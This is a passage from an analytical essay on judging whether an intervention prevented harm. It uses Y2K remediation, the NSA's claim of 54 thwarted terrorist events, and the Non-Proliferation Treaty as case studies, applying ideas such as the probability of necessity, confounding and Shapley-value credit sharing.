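Quiggin relied mainly on what happened to those who had done little to prepare. By his account, observers generally considered Italy the least well prepared country. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe and poorer countries, Quiggin wrote, ignored the problem almost entirely. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet none of these places suffered serious disruption. Small businesses and schools that had made no preparations had few problems, if any, when they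 reopened in January. In his 2005 blog post *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin called the experience of the countries that did almost nothing "clear evidence that the risks were overstated".

Quiggin thought the sensible policy for most systems was "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it. In his view, only a few systems that had to run continuously needed work beforehand. The President's Council, the American body that Koskinen chaired, had explained the lack of reported problems among small firms by saying that they dealt with faults too quickly for anyone to notice. Quiggin replied that this explanation implied fix on failure had worked.

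Quiggin also argued that the evidence was available before 2000. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, and the Los Angeles Times (1999) noted that New York state had done so on 1 April with no significant problems to report. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This goes slightly too far. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a year with three expected critical failures still has about a 5% chance of passing without any. Since about twice as many failures were expected the following year, a clean 1999 was compatible with five or six critical failures in 2000. Brown and Campbell also pointed out that early failures tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can do without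 for a while. Even so, five or six critical failures would have fallen far short of the forecasts of collapse.

### The defenders' reply

The Senate committee judged that the effort had been necessary, but acknowledged that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". It offered four explanations. Outsiders had known little about how far other countries relied on computers. Late starters had done a great deal in the last two months of 1999, using what the early starters had learned. Multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare and worked on their own plants there. Countries that ran out of time had switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand to deal with faults.

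The first explanation describes a confounder. A power station with gauges and hand-operated valves doesn't process dates, so a country that relies on such stations can skip the repairs and still be safe. Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries turned out to work this way. Quiggin accepted the point for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He added that countries still running mainframe programs from the 1970s should have had the most trouble.

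Spending figures partly support him. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored, compared 50 countries using an index of spending adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. The index ran from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Because it already accounts for the number of systems, having fewer computers cannot explain this 159-fold difference. The center attributed the gap partly to some countries' better records and greater dependence on computers, and partly to the falling price of repairs. Estimates in 1996 were $1 to $2 per line of business code, but automated tools later cut the cost to a few cents.

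### Help that the comparison missed

The remaining explanations concern help from outside. In a medical trial, if some patients in the comparison group get the drug elsewhere, the two groups can end up with similar results even if the drug works well. The sceptics' comparison had the same defect if multinationals and software suppliers were repairing systems in countries that seemed to be doing nothing.

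Suppose ten countries each have a 40% chance of a serious failure if nobody repairs their systems and a 2% chance if somebody does. All ten appear to do nothing, but foreign companies have repaired the critical systems in nine of them. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten avoid a serious failure is 50%. Without that help, it would be 0.6%. An observer who does not know about the help will take the group's average risk, 5.8%, as the baseline risk p0, when the true figure is 40%. Repairs then seem to reduce the risk by 3.8 percentage points instead of 38. For a country that made its own repairs, the observer will calculate a probability of necessity of 4% instead of 39%.

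There is some evidence that multinational companies helped prepare countries whose governments started late. Umpleby reports that Italy's Y2K coordinator, who started late and for months had no office, staff or budget, began checking with the main utilities and heard that the work was already done. Umpleby thinks multinationals had probably worked with the utilities without telling the government. Shell ran technical seminars and shared lists of vulnerable equipment in the countries where it operated. According to a January 2000 news article, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, Motorola paid for overtime support that helped keep paging and radio networks running in Italy over the new year.

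A defender could credit hidden help after any quiet outcome, so it matters whether anyone knew about the help beforehand. In autumn 1999, staff at American embassies asked multinationals about local power and water supplies and learned that the companies had been working with the utilities and were not greatly concerned. By November the American government had decided against evacuating Americans or storing large amounts of emergency supplies abroad, although it let embassy families leave Russia and Ukraine. The International Y2K Cooperation Center had also been predicting few serious disruptions since September. But Computerworld quoted an analyst who thought it "ridiculous" that Italy and Spain could suddenly be ready.

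Quiggin argued that if the danger lay in vast numbers of separate devices that each needed checking, there should have been little for late starters to copy from others. But the early checks showed which kinds of device mattered. Engineers spent about a year testing lifts before they learned that lifts were safe, and anyone who started later could skip those tests. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, pipelines and water networks, so a list of faulty models was useful worldwide.

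His other answer is better. He asked why Australia didn't copy Italy if copying worked. A single country could have saved money by waiting, as long as enough others went first. Comparing Italy with Australia therefore gives evidence about the marginal effect of Australia's spending, meaning the difference it made on top of what everybody else was doing. The comparison can't show the total effect of all the repairs in the world, because Italy entered 2000 in a world where other countries had made repairs.

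Small firms and schools probably benefited from corrected software, much of which suppliers gave away, but there is little evidence that multinationals repaired their computers. The lack of serious trouble at these firms and schools in January 2000 is better evidence for Quiggin's view that most of their faults were minor and could be fixed later.

### Turning the clock forward

Engineers could directly test what would happen without repairs by setting a computer's clock to the end of 1999. Few other non-events can be tested this way, since nobody can, for example, rerun a year without a treaty. When Chrysler ran the test at a car plant in Michigan in 1997, the security system shut down and would let nobody in or out. The machines that recorded working hours also failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator moved its reactor's computers forward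 to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Koskinen cited Los Angeles County, which checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% of its "intelligent" ones would have stopped.

The rollover produced a few natural experiments of the same kind, in which users of one product differed mainly in whether they had installed the fix. According to the Senate committee, card companies reported duplicate charges from merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their payment software. A small trucking firm in Portland had skipped an update and could not open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, the systems that ran lifts and air conditioning in some government buildings failed because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades.

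Both kinds of evidence show that repair worked, and the second also suggests that it usually saved the firm concerned from a week of disruption. Neither shows what would have happened if thousands of large systems had failed together. Koskinen, who was in charge of the repairs, believed that if work had stopped two years before the rollover, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and "the world as we knew it would end". This was his opinion, and no test covered it. Stories such as Chrysler's are also more likely to be published than uneventful tests such as Ford's, which found no latent problems with how its vehicles operated.

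The defenders' stronger argument is that some systems would have taken too long to repair after they failed. A shop can replace a faulty till in an afternoon, but a benefits office whose main system stops cannot keep claimants waiting for a year while programmers search the code. The US federal government began coordinated repairs in 1995 and was still working on them in mid-1999. Repairs therefore very likely prevented serious disruption to payrolls, benefits and banking. In *Y2K*, a blog essay written 25 years later, Quiggin accepted that large organisations with systems that depended on correct dates had good reason to do the work. It is much less certain that the repairs also prevented a general breakdown, because the chips that were supposed to cause it were nearly all harmless. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail, but after testing the estimate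 had fallen to 0.001% by the last quarter of 1999.

### The last part of the money

If the first billions went to banks, payrolls and power grids, later billions may have gone to systems that mattered much less. Quiggin sat on the board of a government organisation that was advised to check its microwave ovens, even though it had no date-critical systems. The spending could have had a large total benefit even if the last tenth of it, or the last half, had none, so evidence that repairs saved the banks cannot justify the whole A$12 billion.

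Koskinen said that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew of thought it could have spent half as much and done as well. But the people who approved the spending are poor judges of this. Quiggin pointed out that a manager who chose fix on failure stood to gain little if all went well and could expect blame, perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because an uneventful January would always look like success. Brown and Campbell argued that competition discouraged repairs, because a firm in a competitive market cannot pass on to its customers the cost of repairs that its rivals skipped. They cited a survey in which about 10% of businesses had chosen fix on failure for equipment with embedded chips.

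Quiggin believed that only English-speaking countries had mounted a large response, and he explained this by their fear of lawsuits. The spending figures do not fit this claim well. Sweden ranked first in the spending index, and the Senate committee noted that some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States.

Judging the last part of the spending would require data on similar organisations that spent different amounts, including what failed in each and how long repairs took. Hardly anyone collected such data. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. *A precautionary tale* (*Futures*, 2002) noted how little discussion there had been and found that people most often defended the money as a way of being "on the safe side". That can be a fair defence of a decision made in 1998,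 when nobody knew how few chips would fail, but it is weaker for money that organisations committed in late 1999, after the test results had come in. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, the day it published its final report, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day.

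## Foiled terrorist plots: checking an agency's own count

Counterterrorism agencies keep detailed records that the Y2K debate lacked, because every plot they discover has suspects, dates and a file. Someone who can read the files can judge, for each claimed success, whether investigators would have caught the plotters anyway. They don't need to simulate a world without the agency or find a country that managed without one. In 2013 American officials published a count of their successes, and over the next year several reviewers checked it.

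### The 54 events

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, leaked documents about two secret programmes. One collected records of most Americans' phone calls, showing which numbers called each other and when, but not what anybody said. The government based it on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The other collected the emails and calls of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of a 2008 surveillance law.

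Officials defended the two programmes together by citing their results. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a House committee on 18 June that they had helped prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events" in over 20 countries. In a speech later that month, *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander* (Alexander, 2013), he put the number at 54. Of these, 42 were plots and 12 were cases of material support, such as sending money to a terrorist group. Twenty-five were in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa, and 13 had a link to the United States. Section 702 had played a part in 53 of them and the phone records in 12.

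The claim became stronger as people repeated it. In a chart quoted in ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013), the NSA credited the programmes with contributing to the government's understanding of terrorism and "in many cases" enabling it to disrupt potential events. A slide at one of Alexander's talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED", and President Obama spoke of at least 50 threats averted and lives saved. One congressman told a public meeting that the phone records had interrupted 54 plots inside the United States. By the NSA's own figures, the phone records had contributed to 12 cases, and 41 of the 54 had no American link.

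The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2013) transcribes an October hearing at which Senator Patrick Leahy questioned Alexander. Alexander agreed that the 54 were not all plots. Leahy then asked in how many cases terrorist activity would have continued "but for" the phone records, the same test that defines the probability of necessity. Alexander's deputy had testified that there was only one. Alexander agreed, although he thought his deputy might have said two.

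### Twelve cases, one at a time

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examined the phone-record cases one by one. The Board is an independent agency with five members, at most three from one party. Its members and staff read classified documents, attended secret briefings, watched the NSA demonstrate the system and sent the agencies further questions. They let the agencies check the facts in their draft on effectiveness but did not show them the conclusions.

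For each of the 12 cases, the Board asked what the records had achieved and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting the records of particular suspects. It listed seven ways such a programme might help, and a case could count under more than one.

| Possible contribution | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
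| Helping investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. The first row also seems inconsistent with Alexander's breakdown. He had placed all 12 cases among the 13 with an American link, but in five of them the records had served to rule out such a link.

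The best-known case was a plan to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the United States emailed him urgently asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. An imam whom agents had questioned told Zazi about the inquiry, and Zazi abandoned the plan and went home. The phone records produced one concrete result, the number of an accomplice the FBI already knew about. Agents did not arrest the accomplice until January 2010, so getting the number quickly apparently made no difference.

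### Starting from the suspects

Checking the cases on an agency's list cannot correct for how the agency chose them. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) started with suspects instead in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a study for the New America Foundation, a think tank. They identified 225 people linked to al-Qaeda or inspired by it whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism crimes since September 2001, or who had died before they could be charged. They used court records and news reports to find out what had started each investigation.

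Traditional methods started 60% of the cases, including 17.8% that began with tips from families and local communities and 16% that began with informants. The rest of the 60% came from sources such as reports by strangers and routine police work. NSA surveillance of any kind started 7.5% of the cases, made up of 4.4% under Section 702, 1.8% from the phone records and 1.3% under an authority that Bergen and colleagues could not identify. In about 5% of cases, violence occurred before any arrest.

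For the remaining 28%, or 62 people, the public record did not show how the investigation began. If NSA surveillance had started all of these cases, its share would have been 35%. Bergen and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to be hiding major successes when it had to defend the programmes' existence. They also knew that investigators had used an informant in 23 of the 62 cases.

Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, objected that this was the wrong place to look. The NSA spies on foreigners, so its best work might disrupt plots overseas and never lead to an American trial. The sample also left out whatever the agency contributed after an investigation had begun, and it included some cases older than the programmes. These objections do little to strengthen the case for the phone records programme. The 1.8% was four people in a single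 investigation. By Wittes's count, the sample covered 105 separate incidents, 24 of them from before 2006, when the programme took its later legal form. One investigation out of the remaining 81 is still about 1%.

The objections matter much more for Section 702, since most of the 54 events took place abroad, where the sample would rarely have picked them up. The same Board's review of that programme, published in July 2014, was far more favourable. It found about 30 cases in which Section 702 had been "the initial catalyst" for identifying unknown terrorists or uncovering plots, and about 20 in which it had supported an existing investigation (The Washington Times, 2014). SecurityWeek reported that the Board linked the cases to well over 100 arrests. The Board was evidently willing to credit a programme when the files supported it, which makes its negative finding on the phone records more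 convincing.

### From a contribution to an averted attack

Some of the inflation came from counting support for terrorism as an attack. The phone records arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. Cutting off a group's money may well save lives, but nobody accused Moalin of planning an attack.

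The second problem was duplicate detection, a form of overdetermination. In seven of the 12 cases the NSA gave the FBI leads from the phone records, but in nearly all of these the leads repeated what the FBI had learned by other means. One such case involved David Coleman Headley, a Chicago man who planned to attack a Danish newspaper. By then he had already helped plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks, even though American authorities had received several warnings about him, two of them from his wives. A list of successes leaves out failures such as not stopping him before Mumbai.

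Moalin's case shows how hard duplication can be to judge. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego number had indirect contact with a Somali number it was tracking. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had investigated and dropped years earlier, and reopened the case. The FBI's deputy director, Sean Joyce, told Congress that this would have been impossible without the NSA's tip. The Board was less sure, because the number had already come up in other FBI investigations and agents might well have noticed it without the tip.

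The ruling of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Moalin* (2020) added to the doubt. The judges read the classified file and held that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. They added that any contrary impression created by officials' public statements was inconsistent with the file. But Kris (2020) pointed out in *Setting the Record Straight After Moalin* that a tip can cause an investigation without tainting the evidence in the legal sense. Kris, a former Justice Department official and a friend of Joyce's, had not seen the file. The only case the NSA offered as a "but for" success is therefore still in dispute.

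The amount of duplication also depends on which tools we assume the agency would still have had. The email that exposed Zazi came from Section 702 surveillance, and without any interception the FBI might never have heard of him. But Bergen and colleagues reported that British intelligence had linked the courier's email address to al-Qaeda months earlier, which would have been enough for an ordinary warrant. Finding Zazi may therefore have required interception, even if it did not require the new legal power.

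Third, officials inflated the count by assuming that every plot would have succeeded. They included a plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange, for which one man had scouted the building and written a single page. Prosecutors described the page as "rudimentary and of limited use", and ProPublica cites a newspaper report that his contact in Yemen tore it up. Some plots also fail without intervention by the authorities. The men who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and a car in Times Square in 2010 failed because their bombs malfunctioned.

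These errors compound each other. Suppose 100 plots are under way and two agencies, working independently, each discover 80 of them. About 64 plots will be on both lists, so each agency alone discovered about 16. If one plot in four would have succeeded, an agency that announces 80 thwarted attacks has prevented about four that would otherwise have happened. The true figure may be lower still, because plotters careless enough to get caught are probably also worse at carrying out attacks.

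### What the defenders said

Defenders of the phone records database argued that it made investigations faster. The Board accepted that requests to phone companies might take days or longer and would normally reveal only a suspect's direct contacts, whereas the NSA could look up the contacts of those contacts almost at once. But the records did not help to disrupt an attack in any of the four urgent cases. In Moalin's case, according to Bergen and colleagues, the FBI took two months after the tip to start monitoring his calls.

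James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told Leahy's committee that plots foiled were the wrong measure, or at least not the only one, and proposed a "peace of mind metric". After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, officials used the phone records to check whether there was a further plot against New York. Such checks free investigators for other work, a benefit the Board acknowledged, but the majority doubted that it could justify collecting everyone's phone records. That is a judgment about privacy, and a reader can accept the Board's facts and disagree with the majority's conclusion.

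Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed. Brand argued that a preventive programme might show its worth only when the next large plot came. A programme can be valuable beforehand without earning credit afterwards, and this one's record was too short to refute her. A programme with a 35% chance of a decisive success each year would still have a 5% chance of going seven years without one. The better argument against her is that the files showed the records had added so little because the FBI kept getting the same information elsewhere. The NSA had also ended a similar programme for email in 2011 because, Alexander said, it was not valuable enough.

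Brand's main example was the attacks of 2001. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had phoned an al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had listened to the calls without knowing where he was. Several officials testified that the phone records would have revealed his location. The majority replied that the NSA already knew the Yemeni number and could have asked American phone companies for records of calls to it. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not tell the FBI.

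A final defence is that surveillance deters people who then leave no case file. Scholars who try to count the successes of nuclear deterrence face a similar difficulty. Zazi gave up his plan when he learned that agents were watching him, so fear of surveillance can stop an attack. But the phone-records programme was secret until June 2013, so knowledge of it can't have deterred anyone before then, although it may have added a little to a general fear of using the phone. The argument is stronger for measures that plotters know about, such as airport searches.

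### What the audit needed

While the list of 54 remained classified, ProPublica could not test it and had to rely on the four cases that officials had named. All four were among the 12 that involved phone records, so the public had no names for the other 42. Reporters and researchers could compare the official account of the named cases with court documents. The Board, which later had access to the files, could also see whether the FBI already had a phone number when the NSA supplied it, which court documents seldom reveal.

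Independent review also mattered, because the agencies had chosen the successes they were using to defend the programme. Brand and Cook had the same access as the majority, and neither pointed to an attack that the phone records had stopped. They disagreed with the majority about what the programme should have to show to count as effective. Cook also recommended that the agencies develop regular measures of how much each programme adds to the others. Alexander had conceded at the October hearing that the NSA and the FBI needed to keep better track of what their tips led to.

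## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: forecasts that did not come true

The phone-records audit worked because there was a file on every claimed success. Few such files exist on the spread of nuclear weapons. A government that never built a bomb may never have considered one, and a government that did consider it has good reason to hide the records. Defenders of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) have therefore often pointed to old forecasts that far more countries would have the bomb than now do.

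The treaty took effect in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals while they negotiate disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire a weapon and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations and laboratories. In return, members get help with civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists those four and the original five as the nine nuclear-armed states. *Durable institution under fire?*, a research article on the treaty's prospects, calls it remarkable that there are only nine and gives the treaty regime part of the credit.

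### What the forecasters said

The most famous forecast was a fear rather than a prediction. When a reporter asked President Kennedy in March 1963 whether he still had any hope of an agreement to ban nuclear tests, he replied that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face 15, 20 or 25. If we include Israel, which historians generally believe had a weapon by 1967, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975. Kennedy gave no probability. A one-in-five chance of 20 nuclear powers would have justified his alarm, but it would also have meant a four-in-five chance of avoiding that outcome without any treaty.

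Other people made firmer forecasts. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of such forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts. Four of the lists he describes can be checked against what happened.

| Forecast | Countries named | Later built a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960: able to make a few bombs within five years | 12 | 3 (France, China, India) |
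| Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, 1963: possible new powers within a decade | 8 | 4 (China, Israel, India, South Africa) |
| Leonard Beaton, a British writer, 1966: possible new powers by 1995 | 24 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
| CIA, 1975: had the potential and the incentive | 10 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

Every country that eventually got the bomb had been on at least one forecaster's list, but forecasters were bad at judging how many of the listed countries would go ahead, and when. They were also sometimes too complacent. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most probable date for it.

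### What a missed forecast is worth

A forecast can serve as the baseline risk only if forecasts of that kind tend to come true when nobody intervenes, so the forecasters' record is as important as the forecast. If such forecasts come true one time in five, the baseline is 20%, and even a treaty that made the outcome impossible would have a probability of necessity of only 20%.

Some of the forecasters' other predictions suggest that they were habitually pessimistic. In 1957 an American intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. No treaty limited those missiles at the time, so arms control cannot explain the error. Yusuf found that the independent experts were generally even more pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons.

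The last row of the table, the CIA's 1975 forecast, is a second test. If the earlier forecasts had been sound and had failed only because of the treaty, forecasters who knew about the treaty should have done much better. Yet eight of the CIA's ten candidates never built a weapon. This may be partly because the CIA underrated the treaty, which several of the ten had not yet joined, but we would equally expect it if the CIA had overrated how much governments wanted the bomb.

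The early forecasts were obviously flawed because they inferred countries' intentions from their technology. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation, but very few countries were able to at that point. If the forecasters shared their assumptions, many forecasts add little more evidence than one. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials had long held a common view of nuclear history, the "proliferation paradigm", which limited the futures they could imagine.

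A missed forecast is better evidence that an institution prevented harm when the forecast was wrong mainly about the cases the institution covered. The treaty's defenders have good evidence of this kind. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. India, Pakistan and South Africa built theirs outside the treaty, and North Korea left before its first test. Proliferation also slowed, from six countries building a weapon in the 25 years before the treaty took effect to four in the 56 years since. But the countries with the strongest motives had probably already built weapons, and those that stayed outside the treaty may have done so because they wanted a bomb.

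A forecast can also fail to come true because people act on it, as they did on the ozone warnings. Much of what American officials did after 1963 was a response to these predictions, and signing the treaty was only part of that response.

### Other reasons for restraint

Many of the countries on the lists were American allies, and the United States had promised to defend them well before 1970. According to a 1960 intelligence estimate quoted by Yusuf, European countries that might want a bomb would do without one as long as that promise stayed credible, and West Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan preferred American cooperation to programmes of their own. The Soviet Union gave its allies similar guarantees and did not want them to have nuclear weapons. But alliances can't explain everything. In the 1970s analysts thought the American promise was losing credibility and expected Japan, South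 Korea and Taiwan to build nuclear weapons in response, but none of them did.

The superpowers also applied pressure, and the United States applied much more of it after the mid-1960s. Until then it had been inconsistent with its friends, helping Britain's weapons programme and offering its European allies a share in a jointly run nuclear force. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the next month President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to review the policy. The committee considered and rejected the option of accepting that some friendly countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In a secret report in January 1965, it urged Johnson to make stopping the spread a far higher priority, to press allies as well as rivals, and to seek a treaty.

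Johnson did not adopt the report at once, and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, was unenthusiastic. As late as 1966, intelligence analysts doubted that the superpowers would put non-proliferation ahead of their other aims. But the United States then gave up the shared force, which the Soviet Union had strongly opposed, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty. How much the committee influenced these events is debatable, but they show that American officials were choosing between policies, so a forecast made in 1963 assumed a policy that did not last.

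The new policy confounds attempts to measure the treaty's effect, because it led both to the treaty and to pressure that went beyond it. South Korea joined in 1975 while it was trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The treaty allows such plants if inspectors can watch them, but the United States made South Korea cancel the purchase, which it could do because South Korea depended on American protection. Success of this kind is also hard to count, because a threat of sanctions can work without being carried out. In an ISSF discussion of Nicholas Miller's book on American sanctions, reviewers point out that leaders who expect sanctions may never start a programme. ISSF is a forum for scholars of international security.

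Some countries held back because of the expense or because they did not want the bomb. McNamara expected the cost of making weapons to fall to between a half and a fifth of its 1963 level, but countries also needed a way to deliver them, and most still could not afford long-range missiles. He rated the motivation of most countries on his list as low or unclear. The 1960 estimate named seven more countries, including Italy, Norway and Switzerland, that could eventually build a weapon but showed no interest in doing so. The baseline risk for such countries was close to zero, so neither a treaty nor an ally could have reduced it much.

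### Members and non-members

Statistical studies that compare countries inside and outside the treaty have to account for the fact that countries choose whether to join. Governments that do not want nuclear weapons are more likely to sign, so a treaty that changes nothing can look very effective. Suppose that 80 countries each have a 1% chance of starting a weapons programme over some period, and 20 more ambitious countries each have a 40% chance. If 76 of the first group and eight of the second join, and the treaty has no effect, about 5% of members will start a programme, compared with about 30% of non-members.

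CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 earlier studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. It identifies *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, as the most credible so far. Fuhrmann and Lupu used country characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with country-years outside it that were similar on these measures, and ran a regression on the matched sample. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

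That is a large effect. It almost certainly does not hold for all of the roughly 185 members without nuclear weapons, since most have never shown any interest in getting them. If it did, about two would be pursuing the bomb in a typical year, compared with 12 without the treaty. The probability of necessity for one country in one year is also small, at 5.6%.

CSIS makes the strongest criticism, which is that matching can account only for what researchers can observe. A government that joins may never have wanted a bomb. It may have wanted one but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. Or it may have inherited the commitment from predecessors with different aims, as Iran's revolutionary government did from the Shah. The treaty restrains only the second and third kinds of government, but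 all three are parties to the same treaty, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it. CSIS concludes that statistical methods may never be able to isolate the treaty's effect.

Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged that their measure of governments' preferences was imperfect, but calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. This is some reassurance, though a secret wish for the bomb could well be a large factor, since it is the most obvious cause of a bomb programme. Few countries have pursued nuclear weapons, and those that did were secretive about when they started and stopped, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's findings. The result is decent evidence that the treaty holds some countries back, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many.

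The treaty may also affect different countries in opposite ways. The Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme, summarises a study which found that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting a nuclear weapons programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. Selection alone could explain the second finding, since a government that keeps a programme going despite the regime must be unusually determined.

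A comparison of members with non-members can also miss benefits that reach both groups, as the Y2K comparison did. Kaplow (2015) argues that international institutions can matter even if they only sort countries by existing preferences, because the sorting gives other governments information. A country whose neighbours have all joined and accepted inspections has less reason to want a bomb, even if it does not join.

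### Two causes, each of them enough

Suppose an ally of the United States would have built a bomb with neither the alliance nor the treaty in place, but either one would have been enough to stop it. The but-for test credits neither, because removing only one would not have led to a bomb. This problem is called overdetermination, and it probably applies to several of the wealthy allies on the old lists.

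In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from a joint venture among its partners, which can also be used to divide credit among causes. The method averages how much each cause adds when it arrives, over every order in which the causes could have arrived. Here, whichever of the treaty and the alliance comes first prevents the bomb, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

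The method also works with probabilities. Suppose the chance of a bomb is 50% with neither the treaty nor the alliance, 10% with the treaty alone, 5% with the alliance alone and 1% with both. Together they reduce the risk by 49 percentage points. The treaty reduces it by 40 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 22. The alliance reduces it by 45 or 9, for an average of 27. These averages add up to the full 49. Under the but-for test, the treaty gets credit for 4 points and the alliance for 9, which leaves 36 unassigned.

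The Shapley value is a fair rule for sharing credit, but the 22 it gives doesn't help a government decide whether to keep the treaty. A government that expects the alliance to last needs the 4, and one that expects to lose the alliance needs the 40. The shares also depend on how one counts the causes. West Germany promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its own territory. If that promise would also have been enough by itself, listing it separately from the alliance reduces the treaty's share from a half to a third.

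Treating every order as equally likely also ignores the order in which the causes actually arose. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and ratified the treaty 20 years later, so a historian could reasonably give the alliance most of the credit. The method also assumes that we can remove one cause and leave the other in place. This raises Fearon's problem of cotenability, because a West Germany without American protection might never have signed the treaty. Above all, the calculation needs an estimate of the risk under each combination of causes, and the forecasts and regressions don't provide those estimates with any confidence.

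### Iran and the 2026 review conference

The treaty's record has become harder to interpret since 2025. Iran, a member, has enriched uranium to near weapons grade while insisting that its programme is civilian. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), American and Israeli airstrikes began a new war on 28 February 2026, which President Trump said was meant to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. By late May Iran had still not let IAEA inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025.

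That month the treaty's members ended a four-week review conference without an agreement, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The conference's president said nobody had blocked consensus, but he called a clause saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons "a very important reason" for the failure. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute* reports that Iran objected to being singled out and wanted the members to condemn the attacks on its sites. Iran International's *Iran says excessive US demands push NPT into free fall* quotes Iran's mission to the UN blaming the United States and its allies. Negotiators had already dropped from the text their concerns about North Korea and a call for Russia and the United States to replace their last arms-control treaty, which expired in February.

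These failures are weak evidence about whether the treaty restrains anyone. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and the ban and the inspections stay in force whether or not a conference agrees on a document. No new country has acquired a nuclear weapon since North Korea's first test in 2006, but by the rule of three, 20 years without a new case are compatible with a risk of up to 15% a year.

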